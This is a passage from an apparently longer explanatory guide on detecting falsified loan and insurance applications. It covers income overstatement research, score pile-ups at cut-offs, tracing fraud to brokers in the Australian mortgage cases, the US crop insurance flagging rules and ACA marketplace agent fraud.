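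A lender can prepare for this question by keeping the figure each party supplied. For the van loan, that means keeping the customer's signed statement of debts, the broker's typed entry and the figure the lender scored. If the customer wrote 14,000 and the broker typed 9,000, the lender can start by asking the broker about the difference. Showing that many such cases form a pattern for one broker takes further statistical work, because an honest broker will have a few bad files too.

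### Overstated income

Income is harder to check after the fact than a mortgage, because there is no public register of salaries. Many lenders before the crisis also offered "low-documentation" loans, known in the industry as liar's loans, on which borrowers could state an income with little or no proof.

Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, compared the loans that one major national mortgage bank made through brokers from 2004 to 2008 with those it made directly. Broker loans went delinquent more often, but loan and borrower characteristics explained over three quarters of the difference. Brokers mostly brought in customers who looked riskier on paper, and the bank lent to them anyway. False income could explain part of the remainder, since it makes borrowers look safer than they are, but so could anything else missing from the files.

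Griffin summarizes their evidence on income. Falsification was more common on low-documentation loans and on loans from brokers, and low-income borrowers with low-documentation loans overstated their incomes by 20% to 25%. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida put the overstatement at 7% to 13% at a different bank, mainly among salaried employees, whose income a lender could easily have verified. An employee who chooses a loan without proof of income gives up an easy way to look creditworthy, so a lender might reasonably ask why.

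A 20% overstatement would turn the van customer's income of 2,900 into 3,480. That is well beyond a typing error, and one call to the employer would expose it.

In *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion*, Mian and Sufi (2015) compared average incomes by neighborhood because they did not have each borrower's tax return. For each zip code, they took the growth in income on home-purchase applications from 2002 to 2005 and subtracted the growth in income that residents reported to the tax authority. If incomes on applications rose by 20% and incomes on tax returns by 5%, the overstatement would be 15 percentage points. The gap was widest in poor areas with low credit scores, where mortgage lending was growing fastest.

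Chicago Booth's *How fraud fueled the housing boom and increased poverty* reports that the two measures of income normally moved together between 1991 and 2007. The one exception was from 2002 to 2005, when the correlation fell to zero for loans outside the standards of the government-backed mortgage companies. Areas with large income overstatements later had high default rates.

This method is weak because home buyers aren't average residents. If better-paid people start moving into a poor area, incomes on applications will rise faster than incomes on tax returns, even if every applicant tells the truth. Mian and Sufi replied that the areas in question were getting poorer, which doesn't fit an influx of wealthier buyers. Griffin adds that the zip codes with the largest gaps also tended to have more hidden second loans. This evidence makes fraud a likely cause of much of the gap, but it doesn't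 give a reliable fraud rate for individual borrowers.

The figures mattered because economists were arguing about who received the extra credit during the boom. Adelino, Schoar and Severino used incomes from mortgage applications and found that lending grew across the income distribution, not mainly among the poor. Mian and Sufi objected that treating overstated incomes as true makes poor borrowers look better off than they were. Adelino, Schoar and Severino replied that overstatement didn't drive their results, and that middle- and high-income borrowers accounted for a larger share of delinquencies in the crisis than before it.

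Both sides could be partly right, since widespread lying about income is compatible with a boom that also reached the middle class. Unlike either side, a lender can ask a customer for permission to see their tax record. It could still use area averages as an inexpensive first check. If stated incomes in one region grow by 12% in a year while wages there grow by 3%, the lender should check some files from that region.

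### What the false figures cost

False inputs can be common without adding much to total losses. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) used the highest misreporting rate in the draft by Piskorski and colleagues, 15% of home-purchase loans, and a default rate 1.6 times as high on those loans as on the rest. Someone who believed every file would see 1.09 times as many defaults as forecast (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.6).

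At the hypothetical lender, that would raise expected defaults from 250 to about 273. If each borrower still owed 10,000, as the van customer did, the extra defaults would put about 230,000 a year at risk before recoveries. That amount would pay for a fair number of checks, but losing it wouldn't bankrupt the lender.

The Fed economists also argued that investors based their forecasts on how loans with similar descriptions had performed, so those forecasts would already account for steady misreporting. The same is true of a credit score that the lender built on past loans. If brokers have always padded incomes by 10%, the score already reflects the fact that a stated income of 3,200 is usually padded. This hurts honest applicants just as a blanket markdown does, and the lender's forecasts go wrong when the padding grows.

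This is a reason to repeat the random sample every year. A steady mismatch rate of 5% is mostly unfair to honest customers, but a rise from 5% to 12% means the score no longer describes the people being approved.

### Estimating a pile-up at the cut-off

Outside records cost money, and some facts have no outside record, but a lender can still look for signs of false inputs in the scores themselves. Credit-score cut-offs, such as 620, often decided whether a lender could sell a loan. Griffin reports that hidden second loans became much more common around these cut-offs, where misreporting was profitable. If people can also change the score, more applications than expected should end up just past the cut-off and fewer than expected just short of it.

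Suppose the lender takes nine months of applications, including refusals, and counts how many final scores fell in each ten-point band. Without manipulation, the counts should rise or fall gradually from one band to the next, because nothing about customers changes abruptly at the cut-off of 600. The lender sets aside the band on each side of the cut-off, draws a smooth line through the counts for the other bands, and uses it to predict what those two bands would otherwise have held.

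| Final score | Predicted by the line | Seen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 570–579 | 380 | 383 | +3 |
| 580–589 | 390 | 386 | −4 |
| 590–599 | 400 | 290 | −110 |
| 600–609 | 410 | 520 | +110 |
| 610–619 | 420 | 424 | +4 |
| 620–629 | 430 | 427 | −3 |

The line predicts 400 applications just below the cut-off and 410 just above it, but the lender receives 290 and 520. The excess just above the cut-off is 520 − 410 = 110 applications, or about 21% of the 520.

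Chance can't easily explain an excess of 110. A count of about 400 typically varies by about 20, its square root, and uncertainty about where the line runs raises that to roughly 23, so the excess is nearly five times the typical variation. A real analysis would use more bands and perhaps a gentle curve, and its result should not change much when the lender varies the width of the bands or the shape of the line.

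In this example, 110 applications are missing below the cut-off and 110 extra appear above it, which fits small changes that lifted applications from one band to the next. If only 40 were missing from the band below, the other 70 would have come from further down or from outside the usual pool of applicants. A gap below the cut-off with no excess above it would suggest that brokers were not submitting applications they expected to fail, which may be sensible and involves no false entries.

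The lender should repeat the estimate at scores that don't affect the decision, such as 560 and 640. Some scoring formulas add points in large steps, so applications cluster at certain scores even without gaming. If the counts also jump by 100 at 560, the jump at 600 is weak evidence of gaming. As with repeated submissions, a change in the cut-off gives a better test, because clusters caused by the formula won't move with it.

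### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia is an unusually clear example of scores piling up after people learned the formula. The government used a poverty score, based on household interviews, to decide who could receive social programs, including health insurance. A lower score meant a poorer household, so people benefited from scoring just below the threshold.

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that some local politicians at first influenced the timing of household interviews, which became more frequent around local elections. After local officials received the formula for the score, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. Camacho and Conover concluded that some households had received artificially lower scores.

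The officials earned no commission, but votes gave them a similar reason to get people approved. The evidence of manipulation is persuasive because the pile-up appeared after officials saw the formula and was larger in places with close elections. A natural lump in the formula would have existed earlier, and close elections would not be expected to enlarge it. Still, the pile-up doesn't show which households had false scores or who changed each one.

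The Colombian case also shows the limits of the method. Local politicians were already exploiting the program through the timing of interviews before the break appeared, and looking for a pile-up would not have revealed this.

### Round numbers and appraisals that match the price

People who invent a figure may choose one that sounds good even when the lender has no rule about it. In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, Garmaise (2015) found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported personal assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them. Someone with 96,000 might report a little over 100,000.

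Borrowers just above the thresholds were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, against an average delinquency rate of 20%. Where nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points. If only half of the borrowers above a threshold had lied, and lying explained the whole 25-point difference, the liars would have had to be 50 points more likely to become delinquent than everyone else. Because these effects are so large, the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

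A lender can make the same comparison for any amount that brokers type in. It should compare figures just above a round number with figures just below it. Round numbers alone are not suspicious, since customers round honestly and many choose a loan because the monthly payment comes to a convenient 200 or 300.

Round loan amounts may even be a good sign. Hu and Kraft (2026), in *The Luxury of Rounding*, found that borrowers on an online lending platform who asked for non-round amounts repaid worse. They suggest that people with little money to spare have more reason to work out exactly what they need. But these borrowers were choosing how much to borrow, while Garmaise's were reporting what they owned. A non-round loan amount can be a sign that the customer is short of money without suggesting that anyone lied.

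Sometimes each case has its own threshold. In a home purchase, the appraisal needs to reach the agreed price, because a lower value can reduce the loan or stop the sale. Plotting appraisals in dollars would hide any pile-up at the threshold, because prices differ. Subtracting the agreed price from each appraisal puts all the thresholds at zero.

Kruger and Maturana found that 45% of purchase appraisals exactly equaled the price and almost none fell below it. Some low appraisals will be missing from the data because the sale collapsed and no loan followed. That could explain why so few were below the price, but not why nearly half matched it exactly. The appraisers evidently knew which value everyone involved wanted.

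### Separating honest pile-ups from false ones

A cluster of loan applications just above the cut-off can have an honest cause. The smaller van loan of 11,000, for instance, might score just above 600. A good broker would reduce the loan only until it qualified, because the customer wants to borrow as much as possible. All 110 extra applications could have ended up above the cut-off this way.

Default rates won't always distinguish between the two explanations. Customers with trimmed loans may be short of money, as Hu and Kraft's results suggest, and so could default more often even if every figure on the form is true. The lender therefore needs to compare the facts on the form with outside records on both sides of the cut-off.

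Suppose it checks a random sample from each band and finds a false income or debt figure in about 5% of applications with scores well away from 600. If the 110 extra applications came from honest trimming, the rate in the 600–609 band should also be about 5%. If all 110 contained false figures, as did 5% of the other 410, the rate would be about 130 out of 520, or 25%.

If the rate were 15%, the answer would fall in between. A little over half of the 110 would be false, and the share would exceed half only because a few of them would probably have been false anyway.

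15% of 520 is 78, and subtracting the 20 or so expected among the other 410 leaves about 58 of the 110. Checking 200 files from the band would estimate the 15% to within about five percentage points either way, which is enough to rule out both extremes. If the records miss some false figures, the estimate will be too low.

Some manipulation produces no pile-up. Suppose every broker adds 10% to every income, and this raises each score by about 15 points. The whole distribution shifts to the right but stays smooth, so applications that should have scored 590 now pass at 605 without leaving a gap in the distribution. Brokers who don't know the cut-off also produce no clear pile-up, because their exaggerated scores fall on both sides of it.

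Vague feedback can therefore make a pile-up of scores disappear without making the inputs any more accurate. A lender that sees a smooth distribution should keep checking a random sample of incomes and debts at every score, including those far above 600. If it can get source-verified data before paying out, it can also stop the loans it finds are based on false inputs.

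## Tracing false applications to particular intermediaries

Suppose the lender checks a file and finds that the customer earned 2,900 a month, not the 3,200 on the form. The customer may have lied to the broker, or an accountant may have written a false letter that the customer and broker both believed. The broker may have invented the figure or mistyped it. Someone on the lender's own staff may have changed it afterwards. The lender knows for certain only whose login was used to submit the application.

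### Commonwealth Bank and Operation Claw

Australian banks and police spent much of 2026 trying to trace suspicious files to the people responsible. The case at Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest home lender, began with a complaint to the bank's whistleblower platform in February 2025, and more followed later that year, according to MPA's *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud*. Two whistleblowers accused a mortgage broker and a lender in the bank's private banking division of forging income statements, Information Age reports. CBA reviewed its loans and, early in 2026, reported itself to the police and the corporate regulator over a suspected A$1 billion of fraudulently obtained home loans, some supported by AI-generated documents.

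That is about 0.16% of the bank's A$611 billion of home loans. If the suspect loans were of ordinary size, a random check of 300 files would have had roughly a 40% chance of including at least one. Random checks work well for measuring common misreporting but poorly for finding a small group of people working together.

Less than two weeks later, CBA reported two brokers and numerous accountants to the authorities, according to MPA's *CBA reports two mortgage brokers to police over suspected fraud*, which cites the Australian Financial Review. The accountants allegedly inflated clients' incomes on false statements and collected fees from the bank for referring customers. They therefore had the same reason as a broker to want an approval, although the application form wouldn't show it.

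AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, began Operation Claw in February. It pooled data from 10 major banks and found potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspected fraudulent loans, mostly on Sydney properties. The same brokers, accountants and law firms turned up repeatedly in suspect applications at different banks. AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, said each bank "may see only one fragment".

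AUSTRAC referred around 200 brokers, lawyers, accountants and companies to police, tax agencies and the corporate regulator, according to The Adviser's *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe*. It also received about 1,800 reports of suspicious matters after warning more than 100 lenders and industry associations. The referrals are not findings of guilt, and AUSTRAC said it gave agencies the names of people potentially involved in false documents "for intelligence purposes". Some banks have already ended relationships with customers.

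Investigators can compare a broker's share of the suspect loans with their share of all loans. A name that recurs across banks isn't suspicious by itself, because brokers place loans with many lenders and a busy broker will appear in many files of every kind. If a broker arranged 1% of the pooled loans, about 5 of every 500 suspect loans should be theirs by chance, and 25 would be hard to explain that way. AUSTRAC's announcement doesn't include this comparison, so outsiders can't judge how strong the pattern was.

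Most of the reported arrests later in the year came from an investigation that predates Operation Claw. New South Wales Police set up Strike Force Myddleton in January 2024 to investigate the alleged "Penthouse Syndicate", at first over loans for luxury cars that didn't exist. The Adviser's *Accountants arrested and charged as alleged loan fraud probe widens* reports that police charged the director of a Sydney accounting firm and two of its accountants in September, after earlier charges against former bankers, brokers and solicitors. *Alleged mortgage fraud network faces fresh criminal charges* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports that 35 people had been charged by late November. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations, and nobody has publicly linked the syndicate to the A$1 billion at CBA.

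### Why the broker channel is not a culprit

In November, ANZ chief executive Nuno Matos told a parliamentary committee that most of the mortgage fraud in the bank's review had come through brokers, and that only about two cases had a connection with bank staff. But when asked who had faked the documents, he conceded that in many cases "it's not possible to say" whether it was the broker, the customer or someone else (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Matos claims ‘majority’ of mortgage fraud stems from broker channel*).

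Anthony Miller of Westpac told the committee that the bank was wary of brokers "facilitating or colluding" with borrowers who misstate their finances. Matt Comyn of CBA declined to limit the problem to brokers. Leo Gagic, who heads one of the two broker associations, replied that the banks should say what proportion of applications in each channel involves fraud (Ell, 2026, *CBA CEO pushes back on broker blame in mortgage fraud debate*). *Associations caution majors against blaming broker channel for fraud* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports that both associations objected to blaming the channel without evidence of individual wrongdoing. The broker Daniel Green was blunter, saying that a bank chief would naturally be "looking for someone else to blame" (Ell, 2026, *Major bank CEOs throw brokers under the bus for growing fraud problem*).

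Gagic is right about the arithmetic. Brokers arrange about 82% of new home loans, so about 82% of the fraud would come through them even if fraud were equally common in every channel.

| Brokers' share of fraudulent loans | Fraud rate on broker loans compared with direct loans |
|---|---|
| 60% | About a third as high |
| 82% | The same |
| 95% | About four times as high |

All three rows are consistent with Matos's word "majority". Even the true figure might be misleading, because ANZ's broker share could differ from the market's, and a bank that examines broker files more closely will find more fraud in them.

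If fraud really were four times as common on broker loans, a lender would have good reason to check broker files more carefully, but not to suspect any particular broker. That would require evidence about the individual broker.

### How often luck looks like fraud

A lender's obvious first step is to count each broker's defaults. In 2018 an ANZ manager told a public inquiry that if many of a broker's loans defaulted soon after approval, the bank's dashboards would show this and trigger a detailed file review, according to Business Recorder's *Australia's ANZ lent to customers without due diligence, inquiry hears*. The broker could then lose the right to sell ANZ loans.

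Now suppose that 95 of the hypothetical lender's 100 brokers are honest and 2.5% of their loans default, while the other five manipulate applications and 5% of their loans default. Each broker places 100 loans a year. An honest broker averages 2.5 defaults a year, but the number varies. If each loan defaults independently, an honest broker has a 4.0% chance of six or more defaults in a year.

Of 95 honest brokers, about four (95 × 0.040 = 3.8) will have six or more defaults by bad luck alone. Each of the five manipulating brokers has a 38% chance of reaching six, so the lender will flag about two of them. In total, it will flag about six brokers, about four of whom are honest.

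Two out of three flagged brokers are honest, because the lender started with nineteen times as many honest brokers as dishonest ones. A manager who looks at one of those names will probably miss this. An honest broker has only a 4% chance of such a bad year, and the manager is likely to misread that as a 96% chance that this broker is dishonest.

Raising the threshold to eight defaults doesn't fix the method. The higher threshold would flag an honest broker about once in three years, but it would catch a manipulator only about twice in three years.

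### The 150% rule in crop insurance

The United States has flagged intermediaries in a similar way for two decades. The government subsidizes crop insurance, private companies sell it through agents who earn commissions, and loss adjusters assess the damage when a farmer claims. A law passed in 2000 requires the Risk Management Agency (RMA), which runs the program, to identify agents whose loss claims are at least 150% of the average for their area. The law applies the same threshold to adjusters, counting either the claims they accept or the claims they deny. RMA may set a different percentage. It must review everyone it identifies to determine whether fraud, waste or abuse is responsible.

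Data analysts at a Texas university draw up the list each year. In 2016 it contained 97 agents and 41 adjusters, linked to 1,868 policies, according to *RMA's Utilization of Contracted Data Mining Results*, a 2017 audit by the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General. The analysts also use patterns that the law doesn't mention, such as an agent suddenly gaining an unusual amount of new business.

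The reviews were the weak part. An RMA official told the auditors that the list was far longer than the agency could review, so it passed the names to the insurance companies without telling them what to do. Some companies carried out full reviews and others did nothing. RMA officials called the resulting reports "haphazard". After more than fifteen years of flagging agents, the agency couldn't say how many on its list had done anything wrong.

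A 150% rule on its own would also work badly at the hypothetical lender, where the average broker has 2.6 defaults. It would flag anyone with four or more, catching about four of the five manipulators along with 23 honest brokers. The rule doesn't account for how many loans a broker has. One extra default can double the default rate of a broker with 40 loans but barely changes the rate of a broker with 1,000.

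### Did the flags save a billion dollars?

A separate list covers farmers and had over 2,000 names in 2016. The analysts look for 14 patterns of unusual losses, including some that suggest collusion. RMA warns the listed farmers that someone will inspect their fields during the next growing season, and it reported that this had prevented $1.16 billion in claims from 2001 to 2015.

Some of that saving is probably real, since a farmer who expects an inspector has less reason to invent a failed crop. But the USDA Office of Inspector General found that nobody had validated the figure, and one possible problem was regression toward the mean. People picked for an extreme result usually have a more ordinary one next time, even if nobody intervenes. In the early years RMA only compared payments before and after. Payments to farmers on the 2002 list fell from about $234 million to $122 million, and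 the agency counted the entire difference as savings. It later corrected for crop prices and local growing conditions, but neither correction removes the effect of having picked farmers in an unusually bad year.

This effect could halve the defaults of the hypothetical lender's six flagged brokers. They would have about 38 defaults between them in the year they were flagged and about 19 the next year, even if the lender did nothing. A manager who had sent all six a stern letter could therefore wrongly credit it with the drop.

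RMA could have measured its savings properly by warning a random selection of the flagged farmers and comparing them with the rest, though this would have meant leaving some suspicious farmers alone for a season.

The inspections were uneven. GAO's *Crop Insurance* (2012), an audit for Congress, found that RMA had no inspection results for about 20% of the flagged farmers in 2009 and 28% in 2010. From 2012, insurers inspected half of the policies and the government's Farm Service Agency inspected the rest. The government inspectors referred more than 100 cases a year because a flagged farmer's crops didn't look like the neighbors'. The insurers generally found no abuse, which they attributed to deterrence. That's hard to believe, because farmers in both groups got the same warning and the analysts split most of the list at random. An RMA official shared the auditors' concern. Anyone designing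 a flag should therefore consider carefully who will check the flagged cases and what they gain from finding nothing.

### Better evidence about each broker

More loans per broker help the most. The table uses the same 95 honest brokers and five manipulators throughout.

| Loans per broker | Defaults needed for a flag | Honest brokers flagged | Manipulators flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one year) | 4 | 22.9 | 3.7 |
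| 100 (one year) | 6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 300 (three years) | 15 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 900 (three years at three lenders) | 36 | 0.5 | 4.7 |

The top and bottom rows both apply the 150% rule. It is nearly useless with 100 loans per broker but excellent with 900, because chance affects a broker's default rate less over many loans, making a true doubling easier to distinguish from bad luck.

But waiting for three years of data can hide recent manipulation. If a broker was honest for two years and began manipulating in the third, the expected number of defaults in 300 loans would be only 10, and the chance of reaching 15 would be less than one in ten. The lender could run one test on all three years and another on the latest year.

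Pooling lenders' data is quicker, and it catches brokers who spread their bad loans across many lenders. It also makes mistakes more harmful, because if lenders share suspicions, an honest broker with one unlucky year could lose every lender at once. It seems better to share each broker's loan and default counts and the results of completed file reviews, and let each lender decide for itself.

A broker's client mix matters as much as the number of loans. Suppose an honest broker works mainly with self-employed builders, 4% of whom default. That broker has a 21% chance of six or more defaults in a year, not 4%. So the lender should add up the expected default rates on each broker's loans and compare the total with the actual number of defaults. It should base the expected rates on things the broker can't alter, such as the region, the type of loan and the customer's account history. It should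 not adjust for the number of resubmissions, because that would excuse brokers for the behavior the lender is trying to detect.

Even a careful adjustment doesn't fully account for local bad luck. If a town's main employer closes, one broker's clients may all stop paying in the same month, which breaks the table's assumption that loans default independently. Hailstorms cause the same problem in crop insurance. RMA compares agents within an area, but an official conceded that very local weather and riskier land might explain some of the losses on the farmers' list.

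Checking for defaults also misses some fraud. Rigby and Shackell (2026), in *Mortgage fraud*, a law firm's guide for Australian banks, point out that criminals who use home loans to launder money may put down large deposits and pay on time, so they look like good customers. Rigby and Shackell recommend searching for clusters by broker, referrer, postcode and employer, and reading any recent complaints alongside the results.

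Combining signals can reduce false alarms without waiting for more defaults. Lovell, Rejesus and Steed looked for collusion in crop insurance by flagging agents, adjusters and farmers only if they reached 150% of the county average on every indicator that applied to them. The hypothetical lender could require four defaults plus an unusual number of reversed entries in its submission log. If 60% of manipulators and 5% of honest brokers have that many reversals, requiring both signals would flag about two manipulators and one honest broker, which is much better than two manipulators and four honest brokers.

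This works only if the signals are fairly independent. If the same clients cause both honest corrections and defaults, the second signal adds little.

### Reading the files

Statistics of this kind are best used to decide whose files to read. Suppose the lender takes 30 random files from each flagged broker and checks the income and debts against outside records. If 5% of an ordinary broker's files contain a false figure, and 30% of a manipulator's do, an ordinary broker will have five or more false files only 1.6% of the time, while a manipulator will have that many 97% of the time.

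Because the file check is much more accurate than the default count, the lender can use a loose flag. It could read 810 files from the 27 or so brokers with four or more defaults. On average it would identify 3.6 of the five manipulators and wrongly suspect an honest broker about once every three years. A strict flag would save a few weeks of work but exclude half of the manipulators from the file check. The lender should also read a few random files from brokers with no flag, or it will never catch manipulators whose customers pay on time.

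But the review still hasn't shown who falsified anything. Suppose nine of a broker's 30 files are false, and eight of those nine rely on income letters from the same accountant. The lender can check other brokers' clients who used that accountant. If their stated incomes are false about as often, the accountant is the more likely source. If nearly all are true, suspicion returns to the broker, who may have altered the letters or asked for them.

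The broker could be to blame in the first case too. A broker who repeatedly sends clients to an accountant who overstates their income may know that the accountant does this. Messages between the two would help to show that. Comparing the original documents with the lender's copies would also help, because a letter that showed 2,900 when it left the accountant's office and 3,200 when it reached the lender must have been changed on the way.

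It helps to start with the files that the fewest people could have falsified, such as those where the broker's entry differs from the customer's signed statement of debts. The lender should still check that the broker was the person using the login, since assistants often type up applications, and ask whether the customer had sent a correction.

### From a flag to a sanction

| Stage | What the lender knows | What it can fairly do |
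|---|---|---|
| Flag | The broker's results are unusual | Keep all records and read a random set of files |
| File review | Several files contain false figures | Verify the broker's new applications at the source before paying out |
| Hearing | The broker's explanation, and what customers and others say | Clear the broker or make a finding |
| Sanction | The broker was careless, or knew | Retrain or restrict the broker, or end the contract and report the case |

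The person who reads the files should not know which brokers were flagged, because a reviewer who expects fraud may treat a forgotten store card as concealment. The lender can prevent this by mixing in files from a few unflagged brokers, which also gives it an up-to-date figure for how many false entries are normal.

Verification at the source is a good interim measure because it protects the lender immediately and only delays an innocent broker's applications. Suspension would do an innocent broker far more harm. The hypothetical broker earns 30,000 a year from this lender, and clients with a house purchase under way will not wait for the result.

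The damage can also spread to people nobody has accused. In December 2025 police charged a broker who worked under the licence of Hai Money, a firm that sat between brokers and a larger aggregator, Finsure. Finsure cut ties with Hai Money, and the firm collapsed, according to MPA's *Accountants charged as mortgage fraud arrests hit 33* (2026). Finsure may have had good reasons, but a lender in that position should at least ask whether it can restrict one broker before it drops everyone who shares a licence.

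At the hearing, the lender should show the broker the specific files, the conflicting records and the relevant part of the submission log, and allow enough time to find old emails and call clients. An honest broker can often answer a specific accusation, such as "You entered debts of 9,000 for this customer on 4 May, and the bureau lists 14,000", but nobody can answer "Your default rate is unusual". The lender should talk to the customers separately, because some will have signed forms they never read and others will have supplied the false payslip themselves. If the lender has already reported its suspicions to the authorities, it first needs legal advice on what it may tell the broker.

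Someone who neither built the flag nor reviewed the files should decide what to do about the broker. Careless copying from a client's own figures calls for training and closer checks. Ending the contract should require evidence that the broker knew the figures were false. The default count should not be part of that evidence, because the lender already used it to choose which files to open. The lender can reasonably report a suspicion to the police or a regulator earlier, on weaker evidence, because they can get bank records and messages that a lender can't.

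Whatever the outcome, the lender should record each review in a standard form, including what the reviewers found and who supplied each false figure. After a few years it will know what share of its flags led to a finding, which RMA never learned. It should also mark the defaults it has already investigated and explained. Otherwise an honest broker who was flagged because of one bad year will be flagged again while that year remains in the three-year total.

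## Limiting what insurance agents can enter and change

Tracing a false application to the person responsible takes months, and by then the institution has usually paid out. The institution can prevent some of the damage by restricting which records an agent can open and which facts the agent can enter alone, and by requiring the customer's approval for certain changes. The US government has been trying to do this since 2024 in its health insurance marketplace, where some agents enrolled people who had never asked for a policy.

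The Affordable Care Act (ACA) created marketplaces where people can compare and buy private health plans. Most states use the federal one, HealthCare.gov, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs. About 96,000 agents and brokers were registered to sell through it in January 2026.

### How an enrollment pays an agent

Customers pay nothing for an agent's help. The insurer pays a commission to the "agent of record", the agent named on the customer's enrollment, and uses the license number on the application to decide whom to pay. An agent can therefore earn a commission by enrolling someone new or by moving an existing customer to another plan under the agent's own number. If an insurer paid 20 a month for each customer, an agent with 125 customers would collect 30,000 a year, as much as the hypothetical broker earns from 100 loans.

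The federal government subsidizes many of these health plans through tax credits, which it can pay directly to the insurer. The credit depends on the household's expected income and sometimes covers the whole premium. Someone with a fully subsidized plan gets no bill and may not know the plan exists, whereas a borrower would soon notice a loan they never requested because the lender would want repayments.

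Agents sometimes have a reason to overstate a poor customer's income, because people below a minimum income don't qualify for the credit. Many of these people qualify instead for Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, and agents earn no marketplace insurer's commission for enrolling them there. Applicants also report the income they expect in the coming year, so a payslip can't prove the figure right or wrong.

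Most agent-assisted enrollments go through private websites that CMS has approved. The agent usually completes the application there on the customer's behalf.

### Weak checks on consent, records and notices

GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), a July audit for Congress, found that CMS checked agents' licenses well but did a poor job of checking whether customers had consented. Agents had to obtain consent and keep proof of it, such as an email or a recorded call. But CMS didn't verify consent before agents acted or routinely review the proof afterwards. On the private websites, agents generally just attested that they had consent, for example by ticking a box.

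Access to records was just as weakly controlled. Any registered agent could open any customer's full record by entering the customer's first name, last name and date of birth and attesting that the customer had consented. The record contained the household's income, employment and contact details, and the last four digits of each member's Social Security number.

CMS found agents who ran 600 to 1,000 searches in a day, or submitted more than 800 enrollments. Over a twelve-hour day, 800 enrollments is one every 54 seconds, which suggests that several people were sharing a login. In March 2024 CMS made several changes, including requiring agents to renew their login every 12 hours instead of every 30 days, and the number of sessions fell sharply. Renewing the login this often takes an honest agent perhaps a minute a day, and it makes a login better evidence of who submitted an application.

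Customers often couldn't find out what an agent had done. CMS sent them a notice about eligibility but didn't otherwise tell them about searches, new enrollments or plan changes. If an agent replaced a customer's contact details, the notice went only to the new ones. GAO found the same phone numbers and email addresses on many applications, and some appeared to belong to agents. Some customers learned of a policy only from a tax notice, or of a plan change only when they went to a doctor.

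GAO estimated that at least 160,000 applications for 2024 had likely unauthorized changes. Becker's Payer Issues' *Federal watchdog reports ACA fraud risk* gives a figure of at least 30,000 for 2023. KFF Health News' *Plan-Switching, Sign-Up Impersonations* reports that the 160,000 were 1.5% of applications. It also reports that GAO's Seto Bagdoyan described the findings as indicators of potential fraud rather than a measure of how much there is. One indicator was three or more agents submitting enrollments for the same person and start date. This test would miss an agent who enrolled a stranger if no other agent did the same, and it might include a customer who had asked three agents for help.

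The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees CMS, gave a far higher figure in June 2026, saying that 5.6 million people were fraudulently enrolled in 2025. Rosanes (2026), in *CMS tightens ACA broker access rules before open enrollment*, reports that enrollment fell by nearly three million this year. The administration credits its fraud crackdown, while health policy experts blame a 58% rise in average premiums. Enrollees who file no claims include many healthy people who know they are insured, as well as people who don't know. The HHS and GAO figures cover different years and measure different things, but the HHS figure is 35 times the GAO figure, so it would be unwise to quote either as the fraud rate.

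### Testing the marketplace with invented people

GAO separately tested the marketplace by applying for insurance for 20 fictitious people. It sent some of the applications through brokers who didn't know about the test. The marketplace approved most of the applications, even with counterfeit documents. In December 2025, 18 of the policies were still in place, and the government was paying insurers for them.

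The test can't show how many agents are dishonest, because the investigators made up the applicants. Becker's Payer Issues quotes GAO's warning that the results don't apply to enrollees in general. But 20 applications are enough to judge the controls, because a system that stopped nine out of ten invented applicants would almost never let 18 of 20 through. An agent who invented a customer would probably have succeeded too.

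### Lloyd and Strong's false incomes

In November 2025 a Florida jury convicted Cory Lloyd, the president of an insurance brokerage, and Steven Strong, whose marketing company found customers for it. They had sought $233 million in subsidies, of which the government paid at least $180 million. Insurers paid commissions to Lloyd, who paid Strong for referrals.

The Justice Department's *President of Insurance Brokerage Firm and CEO of Marketing Company Convicted* describes how the scheme's "street marketers" approached people who were homeless, unemployed, mentally ill or addicted to drugs, and sometimes offered them bribes to enroll. Some had no income and so didn't qualify for a subsidy, but sales scripts steered them into saying they would try to earn the minimum. Marketers also coached people on other answers, and supplied addresses and Social Security numbers that belonged to somebody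 else or didn't match.

Lloyd and Strong also exploited exceptions to the rule that people can enroll only during a few months of the year. They deliberately submitted Medicaid applications that were certain to fail, which let them enroll the same people in subsidized plans at other times and earn commissions all year. Some customers lost Medicaid or other insurance and had their medical care disrupted. A court sentenced both men to 20 years in prison, according to HHS-OIG's *President of Insurance Brokerage Firm and CEO of Marketing Company Sentenced* (2026).

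Larger firms have also been involved. *Florida brokerage firm pleads guilty in $141M ACA enrollment fraud scheme* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that AP of South Florida agreed to plead guilty to fraudulently enrolling thousands of people. Its former parent, a national brokerage, agreed to pay $107 million to resolve related civil allegations.

Better consent checks would have done little about many of Lloyd and Strong's customers, who had agreed to enroll in person with a marketer but whose applications gave a false income. Because a promise to look for work is very hard to disprove, the marketplace would have needed to compare the stated income with tax or payroll records and ask about any large difference. Some differences would have an innocent explanation, since a person who starts a job in January will have had a low income the year before. The marketplace could also have counted how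 often each agent's customers received a Medicaid denial shortly before enrolling, since hundreds of such cases from one agent would be hard to explain, even though a single case is unremarkable.

### Locked records and three-way calls

In July 2024, CMS began blocking agents from changing a customer's enrollment unless they were already associated with it or held a three-way call with the customer and the marketplace's call center. In October 2024, it also began requiring a three-way call before an agent could continue a new application on the private websites if the application lacked a verifiable Social Security number or immigration document.

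The protection the call offered depended on its identity check. Call-center staff asked for details such as name, address and date of birth, and an agent could find the address by searching for the customer's record. Jason Fine, an agent in Florida, told KFF Health News that a marketplace representative often heard agents pretending to be the customer, sometimes faking the voice of the opposite sex. One of Fine's clients, Keith Jones, was on the phone to the call center about an unauthorized change when somebody opened another policy in his name.

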